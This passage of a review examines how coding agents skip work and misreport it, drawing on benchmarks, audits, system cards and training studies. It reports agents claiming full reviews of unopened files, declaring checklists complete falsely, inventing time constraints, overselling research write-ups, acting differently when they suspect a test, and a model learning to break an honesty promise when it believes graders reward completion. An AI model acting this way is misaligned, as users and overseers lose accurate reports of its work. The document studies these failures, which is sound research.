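If agents skip files because there are too many to read, dividing the files among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT models. They ran each task 20 times with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction not to, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
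|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46% | 31% |

Subagents clearly improved the reviews. They also reduced the total number of misleading reports, from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But incomplete reviews were less likely to come with a warning, and the number that did fell from about 66 to 12. The Claude models accounted for this lower rate of warnings. The GPT models rarely gave one with or without subagents.

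This doesn't necessarily mean delegation makes a model less honest. Delegation removed many of the incomplete reviews, and those that remained may have been the ones whose gaps were hardest to notice. The main agent may also see only a subagent's summary and not know that the subagent skipped some files. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In such a case, the main agent makes a false report because it assumed, without checking, that the subagent did what it said.

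Checking the subagents' findings solves only part of this problem. In one complete run of the release task, a Claude Fable 5 agent used six subagents, then checked the source code to verify every serious defect they reported. This would catch a false alarm but wouldn't reveal that a subagent had never opened a file.

### False reports in ordinary use

The largest dataset on ordinary use comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories whose developers had made their chats with coding agents public. Tang and colleagues searched the sessions for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns between developer and agent that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or complained.

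GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded episodes the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts examined 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Inaccurate self-reports occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, some of which also involved other problems.

In a typical example, a developer asked the agent to confirm that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

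The 22.58% figure is a share of the breakdowns that developers complained about, not the rate at which agents file false reports. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained a false report that the developer visibly challenged. The number of unchallenged false reports can't be determined from the logs, because developers may have believed them or fixed the code without mentioning it in the chat.

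The chat logs may also omit actions the agent took. More than a third of the discarded episodes involved a claim that the agent hadn't done something it might have done outside the recorded chat. Tang and colleagues were right to discard these episodes, but doing so makes their method poor at finding skipped work. OverclaimBench can detect skipped work because it records every tool call.

Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment fell. Some of that growth may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period and have a higher share of inaccurate self-reports (27%) than sessions inside a code editor (20%). Within each setting, the increase was not statistically significant.

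In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled reports at random rather than relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, chose one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 within the study's scope. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

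A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. This standard was fairly cautious, because a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. But the logs came from developers who chose to share them in early 2026, and nearly all the responses whose model is known came from Claude models. The rate may differ for other users and newer models.

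Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unfinished.

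A collection that begins with users' complaints is likely to miss false claims about reading or checking. A user soon notices when a feature doesn't work, but has no easy way to notice that an agent skipped 40 files. The small number of such claims in the collection therefore doesn't show that agents rarely claim actions they didn't take.

Agents' reports of failure seem to be much more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the evidence, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the evidence. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every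 version it had run. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if agents rarely have a reason to invent a failure.

### Misleading reports that contain no false statement

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a language-model training method that matched a recent human invention they hadn't seen. Neither came close, but both models' write-ups implied success.

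The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little, already existed, or both. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but that a person would have to check all of the research carefully.

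This test covered only two models on one project. It also isn't a clear case of carelessness, because the logs show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. But it shows that checking a report against a log sentence by sentence can miss a problem, since an agent may have done everything it describes and still leave out the fact that would change the reader's mind.

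### How a false report passes an error on

False reports matter in long tasks because they keep people and agents from making checks they would otherwise have made. If an agent finishes 11 of 80 files and says so, the next agent can do the other 69. But if it reports all 80 as finished, the next agent will probably move on and build on whatever was wrong in those 69.

Failing to report skipped work could make a project much more likely to fail, even if agents skip the same amount. Suppose a project passes through ten agents, each of which leaves some of its work undone 10% of the time. The next agent repairs 90% of the gaps that are reported to it and none of the others. If the agents disclose every gap, only 1% of stages leave a lasting one, and the project ends with no gaps 90% of the time. If they disclose a fifth of their gaps, which is about the rate in OverclaimBench, 8.2% of stages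 leave a lasting gap, and the project ends with none only 43% of the time. The disclosure rate replaces the checking rate in the earlier formula, q(1 − cd), because the next agent checks only for reported gaps.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption that nobody ever finds a concealed gap is too strong. Tests or users will reveal some of them, as in the session with the missing database column. But a gap usually takes more time and effort to deal with when it is found later. Among the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long repairs pulled up the averages. Users noticed and challenged the false report in all of these cases, so the figures don't measure the harm from undetected ones.

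An agent can also mislead itself when a job continues in a new session, because it may no longer have the original tool results and may have to rely on notes from the earlier session. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and recorded the total as 14 in a project status file. The user questioned the jump, and the agent corrected the total to ten. Otherwise, the agent would have found the wrong total in the file in a later session, with no sign that it was a mistake.

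When several agents share announcements, one agent's false report may also mislead the others. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines ten claims of a fix made by agents in a live system, and reports that 40% of the claims about code failed a mechanical check. An agent that reads such a claim may believe that a safeguard is active and skip its own precautions, though this effect is argued rather than measured. Ten claims are also too few to establish a general rate, and some of the failures may have been correct fixes announced under the wrong filename.

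The experiment with chains of related bugs, described earlier, gives better evidence that inherited errors do harm. Agents fixed far fewer bugs when the code contained their own previous changes. This supports the claim that unfinished or faulty work makes later steps fail. But the experiment varied the state of the code, not the honesty of the reports, so it doesn't show how many of those failures an honest report would have prevented.

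## Is carelessness a disposition or a lack of ability?

An agent that leaves 69 of 80 files unopened may be unable to review them all properly, or it may be able to but not do it. Capability is what an agent can do when it is asked to and tries, while disposition is what it tends to do unprompted. The difference matters because an instruction or a change in training might fix a bad habit, while a lack of ability calls for a better model or a smaller task.

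The evidence suggests that carelessness is partly a disposition and partly a lack of ability. Agents skip checks that they carry out without difficulty when the software requires them, but they also carry out many checks badly. Some apparent carelessness comes from settings that reduce how long the model thinks.

### Separating the two by experiment

The basic test is to run the same agent twice on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, and to add an instruction to check its work only on the second run. If the agent catches an error only when told to check, it lacked the disposition to check. If it misses the error both times, it lacked the ability or resources to catch it.

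In an invented example, a set of tasks contains 100 assumptions worth checking, of which 20 are false. At another 300 points, a check would be needless because the agent has already seen the answer. Each check takes a minute, and catching a false assumption saves ten minutes.

| Agent | False assumptions caught: unprompted / told | Checks made: unprompted / told | Net minutes saved: unprompted / told |
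|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 9 / 18 | 60 / 130 | 30 / 50 |
| Bad at checking | 8 / 8 | 120 / 120 | −40 / −40 |
| Checks everything when told | 9 / 18 | 60 / 390 | 30 / −210 |
| Ignores the instruction | 9 / 9 | 60 / 60 | 30 / 30 |

The careless agent misses 11 false assumptions when it isn't told to check, but it catches nine of those when it is told, so most of its shortfall comes from disposition. The agent that is bad at checking already examines every assumption worth examining and still catches only eight false ones, so telling it to check doesn't help.

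The agent that checks everything makes 290 needless checks, and the instruction leaves it four hours worse off than no instruction would. A measure that counted only the errors caught would miss this and rate it as highly as the careless agent. This agent lacks the ability to tell what needs checking. Herlein's *Right, But It Wouldn't Stop* describes a similar case in practice, in which a reasoning model passed all 32 test cases and then used up its time budget rechecking correct work.

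In this comparison, an agent that ignores the instruction looks as if it lacks ability. Real agents do ignore instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined whether coding agents follow the standing instructions that developers write in a project file. Compliance rates formed two clusters, one high and one low, and depended on both the agent and the kind of instruction. The test therefore needs a third run in which the harness enforces the check, for example by rejecting a final answer until the agent has run its tests.

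*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a study of agents doing scientific research, comes close to this third condition. It compared eight agents working under enforced checks with eight working without them. All eight checked agents re-derived their headline numbers from saved inputs, but only one of the unchecked agents did. The unchecked agents were evidently able to do this but mostly didn't. They did explore more, with 17 recorded exploratory behaviours, such as trying to disprove their own claims, against ten in the checked group, so the checks may have taken effort away from other work. It is unknown whether the checks improved the conclusions, because 15 of the 16 agents named the same entry, which left almost no difference to detect. The checks also did not address the part of the work where the decisive error arose.

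An instruction also gives the agent information. "Test your program on an empty file" specifies which check to make, so success may show only that the agent can carry out someone else's idea. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) makes this point about a planned experiment in which one prompt both explains the scoring rule and asks the agent to make fewer claims. If the agent then makes fewer claims, it was capable of doing so, but the request might not have been enough without the explanation.

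The result also depends on what counts as a check. Luo and colleagues required the agent to obtain outside evidence about its solution after producing it, for instance by running a test or opening the output file. They excluded statements that the work "looks correct" but included very narrow checks. The agents nearly always checked and still missed many errors, which suggests a limit of ability, though an agent that habitually picked the easiest available check would produce similar results.

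### Greenblatt's case that agents seek apparent success

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest argument that carelessness is a disposition. Drawing mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Greenblatt argues that these models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He calls this misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense", and suggests that the models try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of doing the work well. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that training happened to reward, rather than from a hidden plan.

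In one example, he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted partway through an operation. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them, added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent described this in its report as an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had implemented the change, it said it hadn't.

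Quick admissions like this one are central to his argument. An agent building a dataset put part of the answer into the questions, then showed a neat sample without comment. When asked whether it noticed any issues, it immediately named the flaw. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail and reported that the task was done. The agents could evidently give the right information when asked a short question.

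That is close to the two-run test, but the question may have been a hint. An agent asked about issues has a reason to look for them, and it may not have registered the flaw before. The failed script is better evidence, because the error messages were already in the agent's context. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. He also notes that the agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where a failure wouldn't be obvious. One would expect this from an agent trying to look successful, but the harder parts are also the ones an agent is most likely to be unable to do.

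Telling the agents to be thorough helped less than it should have if carelessness were purely a habit. Greenblatt's instructions warned Opus 4.5 about its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored them. He then added a checklist and a program that let the agent stop only after it had declared the checklist complete, and the agent sometimes declared this falsely. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, it cited time constraints that did not exist. A developer writing for O'Reilly similarly found that Claude Cowork kept pushing to release a project after he had told it there was no deadline.

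A thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6 because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it skipped parts of the task for no good reason. Greenblatt found no prompt that reliably produced a sensible amount of checking, so part of what he observed is poor judgement about which checks are worth making. He eventually settled on a shorter checklist, with separate agents to review the work.

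Some readers of the essay thought it went too easy on the models. One argued that all of this behaviour is what we should expect from a model doing its best to get whatever training rewarded, either the reward itself or work that looks convincing. The disposition would then be more unified than a set of separate habits. The models' quick admissions are some evidence against this view, since an agent trying to look successful might be expected to keep up the pretence. But training may also have rewarded honest answers to direct questions, so it is hard to tell from this evidence which account is right.

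Another reply was that a lack of ability may be the more serious danger. People notice when an agent skips half a task. If developers fixed that habit, agents might still produce wrong answers to hard problems that looked right to everyone, including the agents. This is consistent with Greenblatt's observations. In Luo and colleagues' study, wrong solutions got past the agents' own checks, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

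Limited context could explain some of the early stopping. Opus 4.5 often marked its work as finished just before it filled its 200,000-token context window. But lack of room doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because Opus 4.6 has a million-token window and Greenblatt estimates that its trouble began at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The larger window postponed the problem without removing it, although very long contexts can also degrade a model's performance well before they are full.

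These observations come from one expert user's experience with unusually hard, long and loosely specified tasks. Greenblatt expects much less of this behaviour in closely supervised coding, and he gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year. OverclaimBench, which tested newer models in September, suggests that it had not yet fallen that far.

### An audit of 6,852 coding sessions

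Others attribute carelessness to cost and configuration. Aditya Singhal of Amazon told Nolan that developers push models to be concise because long answers are expensive, and that models pushed too far quietly do less than users ask. Fortune (2026) connected complaints about Claude to Anthropic's decision to save tokens by lowering the default "effort" level, which controls how much the model reasons.

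In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. The text and figures also appear in a post by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis, which Claude wrote from the logs of the developer Ben Vanik, covers 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

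Its most useful measure is how many files the agent read per edit. The average fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 in mid-March. The share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. An agent that edits a file without reading it is skipping an easy check, so these figures come closer to measuring carelessness than a success rate does.

Anthropic's own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium. From 26 March a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions Claude Code gives the model) that limited the text between tool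 calls to 25 words. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

The first of these changes altered a setting, the second altered what the harness kept in context, and the third altered the instructions. None altered the model, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the problems were in the harness and "the models themselves were not to blame".

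That conclusion holds for the three changes, but they don't explain most of the decline in the audit. The next table lists the weekly figures beside the dates of the changes.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | – |
| 2 February | 6.3 | – |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Launch of Opus 4.6, with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | – |
| 23 February | 3.2 | – |
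| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | – |
| 16 March | 1.7 | – |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts to delete earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | – |

The word limit came two weeks after the logs end, so it can't have caused the laziness Laurenzo found in them, although Nolan's account suggests it did. The bug could have affected only the last week of the logs. Lower effort may explain the drop from about 3 reads per edit to about 2, but the fall to 3 came before effort was lowered.

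The launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February is a more plausible cause of part of that fall. In a reply to the audit, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the new model came with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason. So the model and a setting changed on the same day, and the audit can't separate their effects.

But the largest drop, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before the launch. The first figure covers only three days, so it may reflect a stretch of work that needed a lot of reading. Judging from the audit's percentages, the whole early period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in the period that followed. Meanwhile, the user went from running at most three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects. The mix of work must have changed a good deal, and that alone could have changed the ratio.

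Another of the audit's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A script that blocked phrases such as "good stopping point" and "known limitation" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote the script in response to those phrases, so unless someone also ran it over the older logs, it never fired earlier because it wasn't running. The script would also fire when an agent correctly reported a bug that existed before the agent started work.

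The audit also blamed a change that began hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. That doesn't refute the audit's estimate that reasoning had become about two thirds shorter by late February, because the estimate relied on a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning, not on the visible text. Cherny offered adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting as explanations, but the lower effort setting came in March, too late to explain a drop in February.

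The most informative evidence about adaptive thinking came from five other sessions, all from a dissatisfied user who had set effort to high. After reading the transcripts, Cherny reported that the agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The sample is small and selected, and users who followed his advice to turn adaptive thinking off disagreed about whether it helped.

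The two-run test separates disposition from lack of ability less clearly when a model uses adaptive thinking, which lets it choose how long to think. If a developer sets a low limit on reasoning, an agent that fails to check is short of resources. But if the model chooses not to think before stating a version number it hasn't looked up, it has skipped a check it could have made. This looks like a disposition, even though a setting gave the model the choice.

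When Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed that a word limit had lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each model was the same with and without the limit, so the limit caused the difference. A measurement of carefulness under one configuration may therefore not hold after the configuration changes.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

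If sloppiness were only a lack of ability, it should shrink as models improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested something close to this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 165 research tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, that an earlier study had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time.

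They scored the results on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes still vary a lot; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with faults and new formats; rewording still upsets many |
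| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration has improved; discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules |

Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. The average excludes safety because a rare disaster would barely affect it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

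None of the twelve metrics records whether an agent checked its work, so they don't measure carefulness directly. Outcome consistency, for instance, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, so an agent that fails every run because it skips the same vital check gets a perfect score. An agent can also be inconsistent without being careless if it tries a different reasonable approach each time.

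Discrimination bears more closely on Greenblatt's argument. To measure it, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished, and checked whether successful runs got higher ratings than failed ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse at this than their predecessors. Agents therefore often can't tell whether their answer is right, but in Greenblatt's examples they could say at once that they had left something out. An agent can find a skipped step in its own history, while a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Asking an agent whether it has finished should be more useful than asking whether it is correct.

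As its authors acknowledge, the study covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and different metrics could give a different trend. Still, it shows that higher accuracy hasn't automatically brought steadier behaviour.

### What the developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on testing and risks, with each major model. Some of the tests concern false reports. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

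The problem has almost disappeared on that measure, but it persists on OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. In one security audit described by Smyth and colleagues, it never opened 59 of the 100 files, including three with planted defects. It told the user that it had read "the full service source" and reported none of the four defects. A model can evidently learn to summarise code changes honestly and still misreport how much it has read.

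The same card also examines everyday use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 886 of its staff's sessions with Mythos 5 and identified six recurring patterns of failure. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. This is direct evidence of poor diligence in a very capable model, and since the sessions were real work, the model had less reason to suspect a test. But a list of patterns doesn't give a rate to compare with another model's.

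Nolan recounts that OpenAI found its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to modify code that did not exist. Any claim to have completed an impossible task must be false, so such tasks are a convenient test of whether an agent is honest about failure. They don't show whether it is diligent, because there is no work it could have done.

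OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company also told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and the model's awareness of being evaluated. This added caution is sensible because a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a slip that happens once in a thousand steps.

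### Whether carefulness is a single trait

People describe a colleague as careful because someone who double-checks invoices usually double-checks other things too. If agents have a similar trait, the models most careful on one kind of task should also be the most careful on others. When the ranking changes from task to task, "careful" describes only how a model handles a particular kind of work.

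*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends variance components for this question. The method divides the differences in scores into one part that follows the agent across tasks and another that depends on the combination of agent and task. Call these variances A and I. If each agent attempts n tasks, and we ignore random variation between runs, the expected correlation between its scores on two separate sets of tasks is

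A / (A + I/n).

Suppose that I is four times as large as A. With five tasks per set, the number in OverclaimBench, the correlation between sets is 0.56, so a ranking from one set would be only a rough guide to the ranking from the next. With 20 tasks per set, the correlation is 0.83. A weak general trait can therefore produce a fairly stable ranking if a benchmark averages over enough tasks, even though the trait predicts little about any one of them.

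The available results suggest that how careful a model is depends heavily on the task and the kind of care it requires. Behaviour on OverclaimBench varied strongly between its five tasks, and more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Coding agents obeyed some categories of standing instruction much better than others. On the reliability metrics, calibration improved over two years while consistency barely changed. In September, Anthropic reported in its card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts to assert something it knows to be false. Fable 5, a close relative, had done well at honest summaries in a card published less than three months earlier.

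These results come from different models, tasks and scoring methods, so we can't tell from them how large the general part is. They do make it risky to assume that an agent that scores well for honest summaries will also open every file. Slips, skipped checks and false reports may be separate habits, with models ranking differently on each. Greenblatt had heard from other users that Codex was less sloppy and less prone to overselling than Claude, but also less competent on loosely specified work, which would be hard to express as a single score.

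### Agents that suspect a test

All of these measurements depend on an agent behaving in tests as it does at work. Newer models often recognise tests, and some change their behaviour as a result. When Anthropic audited the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed the transcripts. A judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

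*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card does not say which way the choices changed. A model that suspects a test may check more carefully, in which case the audit overstates how careful it usually is. It may also conclude that the files are fake and nothing depends on them, and so check less. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra tracks a related behaviour called verbalised metagaming, in which the model reasons explicitly about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model might do only the checks it expects a grader to look for.

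The distortion could be considerable. Suppose an agent makes 90% of worthwhile checks when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in 43% of audit runs. The audit would record a checking rate of 67%, but users would get 50%. The 90% and 50% figures are invented, because nobody has reported the real ones.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could also distort the comparison between runs with and without an instruction to check. If the instruction makes the task look more like a test, some of the improvement may come from the suspicion. If the agent already suspects a test without the instruction, it may check carefully in both runs, and the comparison would miss a real habit of skipping checks in ordinary work.

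## Can careful working habits be trained?

Two studies from 2026 show that training can make agents better at checking their work on coding and command-line tasks. There is much less evidence that training can teach agents a habit of checking that carries over to unfamiliar work. The usual way of training agents may even encourage carelessness.

### How a score for the result can teach carelessness

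Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each task several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the grader gives one score for the whole run, training reinforces every step in a successful run equally, including lucky guesses and skipped checks that did no harm.

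Such a reward favours useful checks, but only weakly. If an agent slips on 3% of its steps and its checks catch 90% of slips, as in the earlier example, checking any one step can change the outcome of at most 2.7% of runs. In the rest, the agent scores just as well if it skips the check.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out how fast training spreads a behaviour that the reward doesn't target. They show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the output itself, the equation is

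ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

T is the average level of the trait, s is its level in a particular output, and ω is the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. A trait spreads if it is more common in the outputs that training makes more likely, whether or not it caused their success.

Suppose half of an agent's runs include the check, and the check raises the success rate from 70% to 72.7%. An update that makes successful runs 10% more likely then raises the share of runs with the check from 50% to only 50.2%. If the extra step also makes 3% of runs fail by running out of time, the share falls instead. Because training samples only a few runs per task, random variation will often obscure a difference this small.

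Soubki and colleagues also found that a model can learn to skip the work. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained three models for each condition, then tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. One of the three models at 50% learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. None did at 10% or 25%.

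A model that trusts a suggestion without doing the sum is relying on an untested assumption, and here a reward for correct answers taught it to do so. This wasn't the best way to earn the reward, because a model that always follows suggestions can be right only as often as they are, while models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The shortcut probably took hold because it earned reward before the model had learned the arithmetic. Some models in the same condition avoided it, which suggests that chance played a large part. A long agent task is very different from a sum, but it offers similar shortcuts whenever an assumption is usually right.

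The incentive is worse when the grader sees only the agent's report. Suppose the grader gives full marks for a report that claims all 80 files were reviewed, half marks for one that admits most were left unread, and no marks for a claim it catches as false. An agent that has read 11 files then scores higher on average by claiming all 80, unless the grader catches at least half of such claims. A grader that never looks at the log may catch very few. More training won't fix this, because the reward consistently favours the false claim.

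### What models learn about their graders

Such rewards might teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do the job.

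To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. They ran this experiment on checkpoints from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

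| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought graders wanted. A broader test on 14 coding evaluations used harmless preferences, such as one style of loop over another. The models favored the grader's preferences more as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little. So training doesn't seem to have made the model more responsive to the documents in general.

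These checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which is probably why both early copies broke the promise less often than the same checkpoint did without them. The experiment did not measure skipped checks, but it suggests that an agent could learn to be careful only where it expects a grader to look. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model can score well on alignment tests, which makes the fault hard to find and train away.

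More varied training might make this problem worse, even though it is a natural remedy for narrow shortcuts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, reached the same hypothesis.

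If 10,000 training runs are divided evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced in only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 10,000 runs in both cases. Guessing what the grader will check is such a strategy, but so is checking one's own work. Training in more varied environments could therefore encourage either habit, and which one gains more should depend on whether the graders can distinguish real care from the appearance of it.

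### Rewarding tests that catch mistakes

A developer can also reward checking directly. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, did this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model. They had first tried prompting the agent to assume that its fix was wrong, act as a hostile reviewer and audit the fix up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With the audits, the agent solved 184 of 500 problems and used more than four times as many steps as a single attempt without them, which solved 189.

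Training used 230 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and evaluation used another 270. The model first learned to imitate successful and varied attempts. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it had to produce both a fix and a test of the fix. To check the test, the training software made about eight subtly wrong versions of the fix, for example with a boundary off by one, and collected wrong fixes from the agent's other attempts at the same problem. A good test should fail on all of these.

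Each attempt then earned

3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process.

"Correct" is 1 if the fix passes the benchmark's hidden tests and 0 otherwise. "Verification" starts with the share of wrong versions that the agent's test catches, plus 0.5 if it catches all of them. It loses 0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own fix when that fix is wrong, and 0.25 if the test rejects the fix when it is right. The two small terms reward editing in sensible places and reproducing the fault before changing anything. The weights ensure that a correct fix always scores higher than a wrong one. Before the small terms, a correct fix scores 3.0 if its test catches no wrong versions and 4.5 if its test catches them all, whereas a reward for correctness alone would score both the same.

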